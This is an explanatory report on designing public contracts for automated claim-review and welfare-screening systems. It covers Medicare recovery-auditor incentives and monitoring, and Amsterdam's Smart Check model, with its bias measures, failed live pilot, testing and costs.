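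If a vendor borrows at 10% a year, waiting a year for a £1.4 million payment costs it £140,000 in interest, which it will try to recover through a higher fee. Large companies can afford to wait more easily than small ones, so the rule may also reduce competition.

Holding back the fee does nothing about mistakes that nobody appeals. DecisionHealth, citing an inspector general's review, reported that providers appealed only 6% of the 1.1 million refusals that recovery auditors recommended in 2010 and 2011, and that hospitals won 44% of their appeals. At those rates, auditors would have lost their fees on fewer than 3% of refusals. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports that in 2019 providers appealed almost 20,000 of 35,000 refusals and won at least partly in 56% of those appeals, or nearly a third of all refusals. The increase does not prove that auditors were making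 more mistakes, since it may come largely from providers' greater willingness to appeal, which few benefit claimants could match.

### Buying monitoring from someone else

The *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025) sets out the current terms for three of CMS's five recovery audit contracts. CMS hires a separate firm to check a sample of each auditor's decisions every month and expects at least 95% to be accurate. The auditor must hand over complete case files within seven business days. The firm may also assess whether the auditor's letters are clear, accurate and complete, so the contract allows for outside review of one part of contestability as well as of the decisions.

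The bonus for accuracy is small, however. The auditor's fee rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point of accuracy above 95%, so an auditor with a 15% fee would get 16% for a perfect score. It would get an extra 1.5 points for reviewing a claim within six months of payment, which is more than the full accuracy bonus. CMS says it rewards speed because reviews of recent claims have the most influence on what providers do next.

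If accuracy drops below 95%, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, limit the number of records an auditor may request, or end the contract, but the fee does not fall automatically. CMS can also withdraw permission to review a particular type of claim. That threat is more believable than ending the contract, because CMS can stop the reviews that produce most of the errors and keep the savings from the rest.

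An outside monitor isn't fully independent if the agency chooses and pays it. A monitor that wants its contract renewed may be reluctant to embarrass managers who need to report high savings. A public audit office could hire the monitor instead, though the agency would still have to act on the findings.

Shi's evaluation covers the years before these terms, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy bonus or the delayed fee made decisions better. Appeals data don't show this either. HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018), from an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the share of hospital decisions overturned rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016. Auditors were reviewing far fewer claims by then, so the cases from the two years may not be comparable.

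### Paying for reviews instead of refusals

The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* explains that Medicare has traditionally paid its usual contractors a fixed annual budget for a defined amount of work. A benefits agency could do something similar by paying for each review. If the vendor in the example reviewed 40,000 claims at £35 each, it would earn £1.4 million no matter how many it refused.

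This removes the reward for wrongful refusals, but the vendor earns £35 even for a careless one-minute review. The agency would have to audit approvals as well as refusals. It should also not pay the vendor to reconsider a wrong decision, or the vendor would earn two fees from its own mistake.

The agency might lose some correct savings too, because the vendor gains nothing by searching harder for incorrect payments. If the vendor found a fifth fewer of them, correct savings would fall by £2.8 million, twice the vendor's fee. Medicare's older prior-authorization schemes cut spending without rewarding refusals, so this loss isn't inevitable. Paying for reviews is probably the safest of these designs where nobody can measure wrongful refusals reliably.

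### Amsterdam puts fairness first

Amsterdam built a machine-learning model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. No vendor earned a share of savings, and the city spent years trying to make the model fair. In a test on live applications, Smart Check was biased and no better than the caseworkers.

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of the investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing an AI system called Smart Check to take over the screening. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep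 up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check scored applicants on 15 characteristics, including their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which meant the model could learn any prejudices the investigators had.

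The results for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show unfairness to either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
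| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by that measure, but Dutch applicants worse by the third. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that makes mistakes generally can't equalise all four measures across them. A contract that requires "fairness" without naming a measure therefore lets the vendor pick the one on which its system looks best.

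In 2022, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

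To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and wrongdoing that the model could learn. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the correction widened the disparity between full-time parents and other applicants.

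### The live test

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

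Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold would have been an easy way to reduce investigations, but it would not necessarily have fixed the new bias.

Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men. It would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but a model that treated both groups alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. He acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

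Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot that November. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased.

### The critics

Some critics had opposed Smart Check from the start. The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age. In March 2022, it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

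Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for two nationality groups could hide discrimination against subgroups such as migrant women. He also objected to judging people by predictions based on past data, a problem that reweighting could not fix. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a system would raise spending, so an agency looking for savings would have no reason to buy it.

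The critics were right that careful design would not guarantee fairness. But abandoning Smart Check did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

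### When to test

Amsterdam's Smart Check model did well on old applications and badly on new ones, so a contract should require tests on both before full use. It should also require caseworkers to keep screening a random share of applications during the live test on new ones. Smart Check replaced their screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two methods over the same period.

The drawback is that testing delays savings. If the £14 million in the reworked example is a year's correct savings, a three-month test could postpone £3.5 million, or 35 times the cost of the audit. A finance ministry can make managers less likely to cut the test short by including the savings in the budget only after the system passes.

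Test results also need to stay up to date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a Dutch list of government algorithms, describes Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. Another city relying on the entry would not learn how the pilot turned out.

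Kim and Kesari's rule of "no test, no renewal" would catch systems that get worse after launch. But under a seven-year contract, the test could come after years of wrongful refusals, so the agency also needs yearly tests and the right to suspend the system between renewals. The threat not to renew works only if another vendor could take over. In April 2025, CMS gave one of its five recovery audit regions to Cotiviti, which already worked in two others. The previous auditor, Performant, stayed under contract to deal with appeals, according to CMS's *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program*. Benefits agencies could copy this arrangement so that a vendor still has to help correct its mistakes after it loses the work. But Cotiviti and Performant now hold all five regions, which limits how often CMS can threaten to replace either.

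### What do safeguards cost?

Public agencies rarely publish separate costs for bias tests, monitoring and appeals. Amsterdam's estimate of €535,000, for example, covers the whole Smart Check project. That is about €335 per application in the pilot, and less than three months of the savings the city had hoped for. Those savings would cover the tests if the model worked, but the city had to pay for the tests before it knew whether the model worked.

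Medicare's accounts are more detailed. The *Appendices* to CMS's fiscal 2022 report show how much of the money from recovery audits was left after the main deductions.

| Recovery audits, fiscal 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overpayments collected | $464.7 million |
| Underpayments returned to providers | −$41.9 million |
| Amounts overturned at the first level of appeal | −$115.7 million |
| Auditors' fees | −$72.9 million |
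| CMS's administration | −$13.4 million |
| Returned to Medicare | $220.7 million |

Administration cost about 3% of the money collected, but that figure covers more than safeguards. Successful appeals equaled a quarter of collections, even without counting later levels of appeal. CMS subtracts them so that it doesn't count money it has had to return. The accounts leave out what appeals cost providers. HFMA notes that appeals typically take years and that providers bear the cost of responding to audits.

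An independent audit takes staff time as well as money. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing Smart Check. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the tests on its own data and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, partly because it could not recreate its original split between training and test data. A contract can prevent this problem cheaply by requiring the vendor to keep each version of the model and the data used to test it.

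Such audits are still unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which examines five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of AI systems that governments use. An agency that tried the reworked contract could add to this evidence at little extra cost by publishing its audit results and listing the audit and the appeals route separately in its accounts.
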